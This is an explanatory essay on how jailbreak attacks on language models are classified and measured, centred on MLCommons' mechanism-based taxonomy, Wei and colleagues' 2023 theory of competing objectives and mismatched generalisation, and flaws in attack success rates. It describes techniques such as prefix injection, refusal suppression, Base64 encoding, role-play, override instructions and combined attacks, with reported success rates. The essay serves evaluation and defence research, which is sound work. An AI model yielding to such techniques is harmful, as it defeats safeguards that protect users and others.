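# Classifying attacks on language models by how they manipulate the model, and whether this improves evaluation

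## What is being classified, and what a classification is for

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce output that its safeguards would normally block. There are too many jailbreaks to test a model against all of them, so testers take a sample, and to choose a sensible sample they need a way to sort jailbreaks. They can sort them by the harm the attacker is after, by how the prompt looks, or by how the prompt gets the model to drop its safeguards. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, chose the last of these when it rebuilt its jailbreak benchmark in 2026.

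### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, from which it picks up general abilities, some of them harmful. In supervised fine-tuning, they then train it on example conversations, including refusals of dangerous requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training shifts the model towards the ones they preferred. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists both as ways to curb undesirable output and notes that attackers may later try to re-enable the harmful capabilities. So safety training teaches the model a tendency to decline, but the underlying ability often survives.

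Many developers also add filters, which are separate classifiers that read the prompt, the answer or both, and stop the exchange when they detect restricted content. For example, according to Kumari, in *Explained*, Anthropic reported that its Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. NIST warns that attackers can defeat such detectors too, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. A tester usually sees only a refusal, and can't tell whether the model or a filter produced it.

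### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and its data in a single stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing instructions in the input to make the model do something other than what its developer or user intended.

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that handles returns. If a customer types instructions that make it write limericks instead, that is a direct prompt injection, and it does little harm. If a customer gets it to explain how to hurt someone, that is a jailbreak. If a seller hides text in a product page that instructs any chatbot reading it to praise the product, that is an indirect prompt injection. The text comes from a third party, and the person it harms is often the chatbot's own user.

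The boundaries differ slightly between sources. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) treats a jailbreak as a special case of prompt injection, restricted to evading safety policy. A looser wording from MLCommons applies "jailbreaking" to any instructions that a user injects. NIST places jailbreaking under "direct prompting attacks", but also lists it among the techniques that an indirect injection can carry. The narrow definition suits a benchmark best because it specifies who writes the prompt and what the prompt is for.

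### Hazard and attack

A hazard is the kind of harm an output could do, such as violent crime or a privacy violation. An attack is the means of getting that output. The same plain request (the seed prompt) can go through any number of attacks, and the same attack can carry any number of seeds:

| | Encoding | Role-play | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | A request for help with an assault, written in a code | The same request, put to a fictional character | The same request, placed in a field of a form |
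| Privacy violation | A request for a stranger's home address, written in a code | The same request, put to a fictional character | The same request, placed in a field of a form |

If a model fails on 30% of the attacked prompts in the violent-crime row, it might fail 30% of the time in each cell, or 90% of the time on role-play and never on the other two attacks. The developer would want to respond quite differently in those two cases, but a score by hazard would be the same for both. A score by attack averages over the hazards, so it can hide differences between them.

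Maple and colleagues call the two dimensions orthogonal, in that knowing the hazard label doesn't tell you the attack label. Success rates can still depend on the combination of hazard and attack. A model could easily resist role-play about weapons while complying with role-play about private addresses.

### Attack success rate

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked prompts that yield a response judged to be a violation:

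$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{violating responses to attacked prompts}}{\text{all evaluated responses to attacked prompts}}$$

If 50 of 200 attacked prompts yield violations, the attack success rate (ASR) is 25%. Models sometimes violate on the seed prompt even without an attack, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compares the ASR with the violation rate on unattacked prompts and reports the change in safe responses as the "Resilience Gap".

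The formula is simple, but nearly all of its inputs are choices, including the attacks. For version 1.0, the MLCommons team tried several documented settings of each attack on three models and kept the settings that succeeded most often, so its rates describe strong versions of each attack rather than typical ones.

The number of tries matters just as much. Many studies count a request as a success if any one of *K* responses is a violation. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

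$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is about 60%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison that reported an ASR of 0.89 for one method and 0.31 for another. The first score was based on the best of 392 responses per request, and the second on a single response. They also sent harmful requests with no jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

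The evaluator is the model or set of models that decides whether a response is a violation. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models with three evaluators. An attack that translated requests into less common languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, scored 96.0% under an evaluator that only looks for refusal phrases. The same attack scored 2.7% under a language model instructed to check for refusal and rate how specific and convincing the answer was. When the researchers read 50 of the final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which the first evaluator counted as a success because the response contained no refusal phrase.

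In the same experiment, changing the evaluator changed which attack looked dangerous, so the evaluators differed in more than strictness. A fiction-based attack called DeepInception scored 37.3% under the language model but zero under a third evaluator, a trained classifier. The classifier gave the translation attack 62.7%.

Part of this is error, and part is a difference in what counts as success. When Maple and colleagues built version 1.0, they could not always reproduce published rates. One reason they give is that "success" can mean that the model didn't refuse, that it made a real attempt to answer, or that it achieved the harmful objective. The same set of responses can therefore give three different rates.

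The effect of plain error is easy to work out. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real violations that the evaluator catches and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, then the expected score is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and an evaluator is 80% accurate on each. The expected scores are 0.60 and 0.46 because the evaluator errs in different directions on the two systems. Scores for two classes of attack can differ for the same reason.

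When the MLCommons team checked its version 1.0 evaluator against human labels, the evaluator missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses. If those error rates held everywhere, the expected score would be at least 37.9%, but the benchmark's overall score under attack was 18.65%. The error rates must therefore differ between the human-labelled set and the full set of benchmark responses, most likely because the labelled set contained harder cases. This means the published scores can't be corrected by putting these two error rates into the formula.

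### Looks and mechanism

A library chatbot is told never to reveal how a novel ends. One reader asks for the ending in a message written in Morse code, and another spells every word of the request backwards. The two prompts look nothing alike, but both change how the request is written, keep its meaning, and rely on the chatbot to decode a form of text on which the rule was never tested.

Two prompts can both open by asking for a short story about a librarian, yet work differently. In the first, the librarian tells a friend how the novel ends, and the story is the excuse for giving the ending away. In the second, the story plays no part in the attack, which relies on a later sentence stating that the rule no longer applies.

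A surface pattern is the wording, format or style that makes a prompt recognisable. A benchmark sorted by surface pattern would put the two stories together and separate the Morse code from the backwards spelling. In the methodology paper, Maple and colleagues want categories based on the mechanism instead of "superficial stylistic patterns", partly because famous templates otherwise crowd out less visible attacks.

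A claim that an attack "works by" a particular manipulation is a hypothesis. A reader can see that the second story prompt contains an override sentence, but finding out whether the override makes the prompt succeed requires deleting the story and testing whether the prompt still works.

### Three things called a mechanism

Authors also use the word "mechanism" for three different things. A request written in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits, shows how they differ.

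The manipulation mechanism is what the attacker did to the prompt. In this case, the attacker encoded it. A labeller can check this by comparing the attacked prompt with its seed. The MLCommons taxonomy aims to sort attacks by manipulation mechanism. *SoK* (2026), which maps prompt-injection attacks, objects that the MLCommons families mix how a prompt is built with how an automated search found it. The objection has some merit, because two searches can produce the same kind of prompt and one search can produce several kinds.

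A training-failure explanation is an account of why safety training left the gap. NIST gives two. In "mismatched generalization", an input lies outside what safety training covered but inside what the model learned to understand. NIST explains Base64, ciphers and translation into less common languages this way. In "competing objectives", safety goals conflict with something else the model learned to do, such as following instructions. NIST's examples include role-play, telling the model to begin with a "yes" and forbidding it to refuse. These explanations are broader than manipulation mechanisms and harder to verify, since an outside tester rarely knows what was in the safety training. The same attack can also fit either explanation. An elaborate role-play might succeed because it sets helpfulness against caution, or because safety training contained nothing like it.

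The internal mechanism is what changes in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, when an attack succeeds. The encoded request might never trigger the activity that normally comes before a refusal, or it might trigger that activity only for something later to override it. The prompt alone doesn't show which happened. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals while it writes and can interrupt a harmful answer, but a classifier that worked wouldn't by itself explain how the attack succeeded.

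The three don't necessarily correspond. Two manipulations could have the same internal effect, and one manipulation could have different effects in different models. What was done to the prompt therefore doesn't determine the outcome on its own. According to slides for *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a system for re-running published attacks under common conditions, a wrapping style that works on one model can be nearly ineffective on another.

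### Four tests

A classification can be neat, and useful for filing, without making evaluation any better. To improve evaluation it has to pass four tests.

1. Independent labellers agree. People who didn't write the taxonomy should put the same prompt in the same class, otherwise the score for a class depends on who did the sorting. Mixed attacks are the hard part. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a jailbreak usually combines several distinct techniques, while the MLCommons rules give each prompt exactly one class and leave out prompts in which no single mechanism dominates. Good agreement on what remains would say little about the prompts left out. It also has to be agreement about attacks: the reliability of 0.88 that the MLCommons team reports for version 1.0 concerns whether *responses* were violations.

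2. Coverage can be stated and checked. Suppose a model fails on 40% of role-play prompts and 10% of encoded ones. A test set with four role-play prompts for every encoded one gives an ASR of 34%, and the reverse mix gives 16%, with no change in the model. Stating the mix by class exposes this. But a benchmark can fill every class in its own taxonomy and still miss attacks that the taxonomy has no place for, so the check needs attacks that somebody else collected.

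3. A class's score predicts results on held-out attacks of that class, meaning attacks that played no part in building or tuning the test. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a success probability under a stated threat model, much as a trial result is an estimate for a wider group of patients. A class score works the same way: the attacks tested stand in for the rest of the class. The fair comparison is with a forecast from the model's overall average. If the class score does no better, the attacks inside a class differ too much for the label to carry information.

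4. A failure in a class points to a repair that helps across the class. Training a model to spot one famous template fixes that template. A better repair also helps on held-out attacks of the same kind, and does so without making the model refuse harmless prompts that happen to look similar, a side effect that Maple and colleagues raise for version 1.0. The nearest thing to a positive example so far is *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), in which GPT-5 got better at detecting jailbreaks once its prompt included a taxonomy of techniques. That is partial support at best, since the gain was in recognising attacks and came from supplying a whole taxonomy. The test asks for something more specific: find a weakness in one class, fix it, and see whether the fix holds for attacks of that class that the repairers never saw.

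## Conceptual work: the rival ways of sorting attacks

Most organisations that deal with jailbreaks sort them by the harm that could result, by how serious a particular jailbreak is, or by how the attacker produced it, rather than by mechanism. These three approaches suit different purposes.

### Harm

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, maintains a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first and counts jailbreaking as a form of it. Other entries include leaks of sensitive information, misinformation and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power to act than its task needs. Someone building a shop chatbot can use the list to decide how to handle each risk, but it doesn't help with choosing test attacks because it puts every jailbreak under the same entry.

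NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks on generative models by the attacker's objective: disrupting the system, corrupting its output, extracting private information or enabling misuse. This gives security teams a shared vocabulary and separates, for example, a seller who plants text in a product description from a customer who asks for a weapon. But most jailbreaks fall under misuse, so NIST has to distinguish them by technique.

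Harm categories work best for reporting risk to people outside the lab, such as officials who worry about weapons. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results, covers nine risk areas. In November 2026 it listed the chance of breaking Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt as 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. But these figures combine single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so an engineer couldn't tell from them alone what to fix.

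### Severity

A rude poem and working malware can each count as one violation in an attack success rate, but a severity rating distinguishes them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It applies only to jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating software vulnerabilities, and describes four components, each with a scale from 0 to 3:

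| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it | It works without redesign across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
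| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, and sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic would score zero for capability gain, even if anyone could find it, because criminals already sell that service. It could score higher if the model's help produced a better attack than the ones on sale. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

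Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July 2026. Under that draft, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets the lowest rating without further scoring. The appendix gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak with the same output scores zero for capability gain.

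This makes sense for deciding which reports to deal with first. A shared scale might also shorten some arguments over severity. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that labs listen to outside testers but contest how severe their findings are. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models' safeguards, so he has a side in these disputes.

A severity rating applies to a jailbreak that somebody has already found, so it is little help in finding the next one. It is also an awkward benchmark category, because a model's results could improve from year to year as the baseline moves, even if the model stayed the same.

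### Origin

Researchers also sort attacks by how the attacker produced them. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (Hossain, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 defence system SelfDefend as an example. SelfDefend's categories include jailbreaks written by people, found by an optimisation procedure or generated by another model. It also has categories for "indirect" and "multilingual" jailbreaks, which describe the prompt rather than its origin, so the scheme mixes two ways of sorting.

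Sorting attacks by origin helps estimate the resources an attack needs and who could carry it out. Some optimisation methods need the model's internal weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) shows how much the method of assembly can matter. FAR.AI built attacks from more than 60 public techniques, either by combining them at random or with expert guidance. It called an attack "universal" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk domain. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 1,000 randomly assembled attacks yielded 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 expert-guided attacks yielded 385. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. Both methods drew on the same techniques, so a list of techniques wouldn't have revealed the difference.

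Sorting attacks by origin does little to explain why they work, since a person and a search program can produce the same prompt.

### Manipulation mechanism

Sorting attacks by how they manipulate the model is mainly useful for designing tests and repairs. If the classes are good, a tester can work through them and see which ones the tests have missed. MLCommons, whose jailbreak taxonomy is the main example, lists testing attacks from all its branches among its priorities. The classes don't show how much harm an answer could do. Using them also means assuming that attacks in the same class succeed for related reasons, an assumption that harm categories don't need.

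That assumption comes from work in 2023, when people were sharing ChatGPT jailbreaks on social media and developers were updating their models against them. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked why safety training kept failing and proposed two general causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. NIST now gives the same two causes.

### Competing objectives

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe. Wei and colleagues reasoned that an attacker could write a prompt for which refusing would conflict strongly with the first two goals.

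One attack they derived from this is prefix injection, in which the user tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model begins with the phrase. A refusal rarely follows such an opening in the text the model first trained on, so the most likely continuation is an answer to the harmful request.

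Another attack is refusal suppression, in which the user forbids the phrases that refusals normally contain. Following the instruction makes those phrases less likely, so the model starts to answer instead, and it tends to finish an answer it has started.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective itself. They point to InstructGPT, the OpenAI method on which they say GPT-4 builds. In simplified form, it maximises

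$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(z)]$$

Here *r* estimates how much people would like the answer *y* to the prompt *x*. The KL term measures how far the model π has moved from π₀, the model before this stage of training. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text *z* well, and β and γ set the weights of these two terms. Safety enters the objective through *r*, while the other two terms pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. A larger model or more data wouldn't remove those terms, so Wei and colleagues conclude that scale alone can't fix competing objectives.

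This argument has a gap, because developers calculate these terms on their own training prompts, and the attacker's prompt may be unlike any of them. If the training set had contained many prefix injections and rewarded refusing them, *r* might have outweighed the other terms. A prefix injection could therefore succeed simply because safety training didn't cover it, which is the other explanation.

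### Mismatched generalisation

A model's first stage of training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so Wei and colleagues looked for forms of input that the model understands but its safety training probably left out. Their main example was Base64, but they also considered prompts in plain English. These might fall outside safety training if the user makes a long series of unrelated requests, asks for an unusual output format or asks the model to imitate a particular website.

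Unlike competing objectives, this explanation predicts that the weakness will appear only once a model is capable enough to understand the attack. A model that can't read Base64, for example, can't obey a harmful request written in it. Scaling models up could therefore make them more vulnerable.

### What the 2023 experiment tested

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, and labelled the answers by hand. An on-topic answer counted as a success whether or not it was accurate. For the simple attacks, they also tested altered versions to see which part did the work:

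| Version of the prompt | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening required | 22% | 0% |
| Opening changed to a plain "Hello!" | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal phrases forbidden | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Only the answer in Base64 | 6% | 3% |

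The refusal-suppression result shows fairly clearly that the specific rules matter, since a prompt with much the same structure but reversed rules never worked. The evidence for agreeable openings is weaker, because the test used 32 requests, so the rates of 22% and 6% represent seven successes and two.

In the Base64 rows, encoding only the request worked on three of 32 requests on GPT-4, against eleven when the answer was encoded as well. If the attack worked simply because the model fails to recognise danger in encoded text, encoding the request should account for most of its success. Wei and colleagues suggest that whether the model refuses depends partly on what it has already written, and that prefix injection exploits the same dependence. So their best example of mismatched generalisation seems to rely on a mechanism that belongs with competing objectives.

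The prediction about capability was better supported. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't make sense of the Base64 prompts, and 91% of its responses neither refused nor answered the request. GPT-4 could read them and complied with about a third. By contrast, the most successful role-play prompt from a jailbreak-sharing site worked less often on GPT-4 (75% of requests) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97%), and never worked on Claude.

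Combined attacks were the strongest. One worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude. On 317 new requests that the researchers hadn't seen when designing the attacks, the rates were 93% and 87%. For every one of the original 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model, though counting the best of 28 tries overstates the attacker's success.

The new requests show that the attacks weren't tailored to the original 32, but not that the two causes make good classes, because the attacks were the same. If the classes were good, attacks with the same supposed cause would succeed and fail together, and the published results suggest they don't. Of the attacks supposed to exploit mismatched generalisation, a run of unrelated requests worked on Claude 47% of the time, Base64 worked 38% of the time, and asking for a Wikipedia article never worked.

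The theory can explain this result if Claude's safety training happened to cover Wikipedia articles, but it could explain the opposite result just as easily. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly with proprietary models. The two causes were a good source of ideas for new attacks, but they are too broad to predict how well a particular attack will work.

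Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and this training may have protected it against most attacks of that kind. Three of the four popular role-play prompts failed on every request, and the fourth worked on 9% (the paper's text gives 0% for all four). But Claude also refused a harmless request inside the same role-plays, and other kinds of attack still worked.

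### What became of the theory

Later authors have cited the two causes much more often than they have tested them. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks for models that handle images as well as text, presents them as the reason jailbreaks succeed and applies them to these newer models too. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) more cautiously calls them a prominent hypothesis. It says that researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail against certain attacks, and it proposes finer categories based on the domains of language that a model's training covers.

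*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tries to test mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually, because safety training may have covered each technique but not the combination. Even if the combined attack clearly succeeds, competing objectives could be the cause, since adding techniques can also add pressure to comply.

The impression that any determined attacker will get through cheaply has held up least well. The strongest 2023 combination would have passed FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, if we ignore the difference in the requests. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran its 1,500 attacks against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak on either. It estimates that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,200, compared with about $58 for Grok 4.5.

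This doesn't refute the 2023 theory. FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques, which developers could prepare for, and describes its test as a floor. Anthropic also surrounds Fable 5 with separate classifiers, so the model's safety training might still fail in the ways the theory describes while the classifiers catch the result. Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. They warned that a weaker filter would miss anything only the stronger model could read.

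### The case for sorting by what an attack unlocks

Suppose a company discovers two jailbreaks of its chatbot. One uses a new cipher to make it insult a politician, and the other uses a familiar role-play to make it write a working exploit for hospital software. A sensible security team would deal with the role-play first, even though a researcher might find the cipher more interesting. Kumari reports a similar view from Microsoft, which holds that an incident's severity depends on its consequences and not on the technique alone.

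Some defences also target content. Anthropic trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four kinds of use, from prohibited activities such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known bugs. If a classifier can recognise ransomware in an answer, it may not matter whether the user asked for it in a story or a cipher. A defender who relies on such a classifier has good reason to organise testing by what the classifier must recognise.

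Hossain and colleagues built a dataset on this principle. They argue that existing taxonomies capture an attack's form or generation method but neglect the attacker's goal. They applied 912 strategies to each of 125 harmful requests, producing 114,000 prompts. They then sorted the prompts into 14 kinds of cyberattack, such as phishing, malware and privilege escalation (gaining unauthorized access rights within a system), and ranked the strategies within each kind. A defender mainly worried about phishing could start with the strategies ranked highest for it.

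Six language models voted on the category of each of the 125 plain requests, and all 912 disguised versions were given the same category as their originals. The labels therefore rest on 125 decisions, an average of about nine per category, and are less detailed than the size of the dataset suggests. A prompt's label can't depend on the strategy used to disguise it, so in practice this is a classification of cybersecurity hazards.

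The ranking has a different problem, which is that its score doesn't depend on a model's answer. The score rises when the disguised prompt stays close in meaning to the original and when a classifier finds it less harmful. It falls for near-copies and for prompts that have lost their harmful content. A strategy could therefore rank first for phishing because it hides the request well, and still get nothing useful out of the model. Hossain and colleagues do use their trained prompt generators against target models, but in a separate step.

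### Can a benchmark simply use both?

Evaluators can use both axes. Hossain and colleagues need both, since they couldn't rank strategies within each kind of cyberattack without a list of strategies. Severity ratings also depend on technique. The Forum's capability scope component covers whether the same jailbreak works on unrelated tasks. Anthropic's draft allows a higher rating when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch, and judging that requires some idea of why the jailbreak works. Even a filter aimed at content can miss some attacks because of their mechanism, such as those that get the model to answer in an encoding the filter can't read.

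This reply is fair, but it ignores how much testing is required. FAR.AI's list of about 60 techniques, crossed with its five risk domains, gives 300 combinations. At 100 prompts each, that means 30,000 answers to judge for every model. Allowing pairs of techniques adds 8,850 combinations. Testers who can't do this much will have to use small samples. With 30 prompts and a true success rate of 20%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In practice a benchmark has to cover one axis thoroughly and the other less thoroughly, so its designers still have to decide which matters more.

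The reply is also too weak to justify labeling attacks by mechanism, because almost any second label is "complementary" to a hazard label, even the first letter of the prompt. Mechanism labels are worth the extra work only if they help a tester who already knows the hazard to predict or repair failures. The two causes from 2023 look too coarse for that, since attacks with the same supposed cause ranged from 0% to 47% on a single model. Narrower classes, based on what the attacker did to the prompt, might do better.

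## How MLCommons built a taxonomy around mechanisms

MLCommons published classes of this narrower kind in February 2026, in the methodology paper by Maple and colleagues that it now calls Jailbreak 0.7. The paper sets out a taxonomy and a procedure for building a benchmark on it, but gives no scores. MLCommons stressed in its announcement that the work is not a benchmark release.

The team had good reason to hold back, because it hadn't yet worked out how reliable its evaluator was on each kind of attack. An evaluator can be reasonably accurate on average and still be very bad at a particular task, such as reading encoded answers.

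### The trouble with an unsorted test set

People share role-play templates and personas widely, so informal collections of jailbreaks contain many of them and fewer encodings and small rewordings. A developer who trains a model to resist the well-known templates can then score well on such a collection without doing much about other attacks.

Comparisons over time also become less reliable, because a different mix of attacks can change the attack success rate even when the model stays the same, as in the earlier example of role-play and encoded prompts. If a benchmark adds and drops attacks between releases without classifying them, nobody can tell how much of an improved score comes from the model. Two organisations' results from the same year can also be hard to compare if both test "role-play" but use different prompts for it.

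MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* used descriptive labels such as "template-based". According to Maple and colleagues, users of the early benchmarks struggled to tell which manipulations a model resisted and whether a failure under one hazard would recur under another when the attack was similar.

Much of the argument concerns auditors. A hospital that tells a regulator its chatbot resists jailbreaks should be able to say which ones it tested and why it chose them. With a taxonomy, it can show that it tested at least one attack of every type, or list the types it left out. This would be useful even if the types had little to do with why models fail.

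### Six requirements

Maple and colleagues derive six requirements from these problems, each paired with the failure it should prevent:

| | Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The taxonomy covers only what a user can do in a single prompt | A test mixes jailbreaks with poisoned training data and tool exploits, so nobody can tell whether the prompt or the surrounding system caused a failure |
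| R2 | The top-level classes follow the method of bypass, not the harm | Encoded and reworded requests both end up under "policy evasion", which hides the defence that failed |
| R3 | Each prompt belongs to exactly one leaf, the lowest level of the tree | A prompt counts in several classes, which inflates coverage and spoils comparisons between releases |
| R4 | Each branching point uses a single criterion | The tree splits by intent in one place and by format in another, so a new attack fits in several places |
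| R5 | Each class contains prompts that a tester can run | A class such as "indirect reasoning abuse" stays too abstract to test |
| R6 | The classes span the major kinds of manipulation | The test concentrates on role-play and misses attacks behind many real failures |

Two of the four tests for a useful classification have counterparts among the six requirements. R3 is meant to make labellers agree, and R6 is about coverage. But none of the six requires a class's score to predict results on held-out attacks, or a repair to help across the class. R2 comes closest, because Maple and colleagues justify it partly by saying that classes based on mechanism match how developers design defences. That may be true, but R2 doesn't require anyone to check. A taxonomy could meet all six requirements and still group attacks that have nothing in common in how they affect a model.

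The paper also scores eight earlier prompt-focused taxonomies against the six requirements. Together they get 13 of 48 possible ticks, and the best gets three. The MLCommons taxonomy gets all six.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the same people wrote the requirements, designed a taxonomy to meet them and judged which taxonomies met them. Some of the requirements also depend on what a taxonomy is for. One that covers conversations as well as single prompts fails R1 because it covers more, which somebody who wanted to test conversations would count in its favour. So the comparison is decent evidence that nobody had built a taxonomy for this particular job, but weak evidence that the new one describes attacks better.

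At least one of the six ticks, the one for coverage, is also generous. R6 lists translation among the kinds of attack that a taxonomy should span, but the paper excludes multilingual and cross-lingual attacks. There are practical reasons for this, such as the need to judge answers in many languages, but it leaves the taxonomy with no place for the translation attack from Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

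### Building the tree

The team began by choosing to classify attacks by how an attacker changes a single prompt to make a model break its safety constraints. Every branch had to reflect a difference in how the prompt was changed. The team chose a single tree over several independent labels because a tree makes it simpler to give each attack one place.

The taxonomy therefore excludes attacks that unfold over a conversation, attacks on training, attacks on the software around the model, and instructions hidden in documents or web pages. It also excludes schemes that mainly deceive people, such as phishing.

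The team then searched four databases of research papers for work from 2015 to 2025. It also searched code repositories and online lists of attacks, because some influential jailbreaks appeared there before anyone wrote a paper about them. The search followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for literature reviews in which researchers fix the search terms in advance, remove duplicates, screen titles and abstracts, and then read the remaining papers in full. The team kept sources in English that described an attack through the prompt in enough detail to classify it. It classified reusable kinds of attack, such as a recurring way of misspelling words, rather than individual prompts.

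The team can also admit a famous attack by consensus if the press covers it widely, practitioners take it up quickly or an outside body shows interest in testing it. This keeps the taxonomy current, but it also introduces some of the bias towards famous attacks that the project set out to correct. Published papers have a similar bias, since researchers tend to study attacks that other researchers have studied. The team tries to limit the bias by keeping the famous attacks in a separate record, sampling by mechanism and adding examples to branches that seem to have too few.

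After collecting the attacks, the team drafted a tree from existing taxonomies and its members' experience, then tried to place every attack in it. It flagged any attack that fitted two leaves or none, and any that made a leaf a catch-all. The team first tried to fix these problems by tightening a definition. If that failed, it split or merged classes. After each change, it sorted the whole collection again.

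Some attacks may still not fit the taxonomy. One of the paper's examples is a prompt that exploits the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, which has little to do with wording or encoding. The team then describes what is new about the attack, looks for others that use the same trick, and adds a trial branch. It keeps the branch only if it explains something that the old tree didn't.

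The process stops when five conditions hold:

- the tree needs no new top-level branch;
- no class needs splitting or merging;
- no two classes describe the same manipulation;
- every leaf and every major branch has at least one real example;
- every collected attack fits exactly one leaf.

The taxonomy also has to meet some softer conditions, such as staying small enough to use and drawing distinctions that make sense to people who test models. One of these conditions allows several labels per attack in branches designed for that, which is in tension with R3.

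The five conditions are sensible, but the team used them to test the tree on the same attacks that shaped it. Those attacks were also easier to classify than attacks in general, because the team excluded studies that gave too little detail for unambiguous placement and set aside prompts in which no single manipulation dominates. It is therefore not surprising that each remaining attack fits a single leaf.

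The conditions also don't require two people to sort the same attacks separately and compare their answers. A single group that re-sorted its own collection until no attack changed category would satisfy all five. Maple and colleagues do call agreement between annotators a prerequisite for meaningful analysis, and they prepared for it with a labelling guide that gives each leaf a definition, cues for what belongs and what doesn't, and at least one standard example.

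A guide makes agreement possible, but showing that people agree takes an experiment in which outsiders label prompts they haven't seen and the researchers count those the outsiders reject as too mixed.

### Families, categories and leaves

The finished tree has four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves. The version 1.0 paper by Maple and colleagues uses most of the category names below, and *SoK*, the map of prompt-injection attacks, lists the one for automated search:

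| Family | Category | What changes in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Plain perturbations | Letters, punctuation or a few words, which somebody edits by hand for one request |
| Perturbation | Transfer text perturbations | Added strings or new wordings, which somebody develops for reuse on many requests |
| Encoding Abuse | Encoding and Unicode tricks | The characters that represent the request |
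| Encoding Abuse | Wrappers and schemas | The container around the request, such as a form or a data file |
| Overt Carriers | Direct override patterns | An open instruction to disregard the rules |
| Overt Carriers | Role-play and template jailbreaks | A persona or a set of invented rules for the model to follow |
| Composition and Ordering | Context framing and deception | An innocent-looking setting around the request |
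| Composition and Ordering | Prompt optimisation and search | An arrangement that an automated search has refined |

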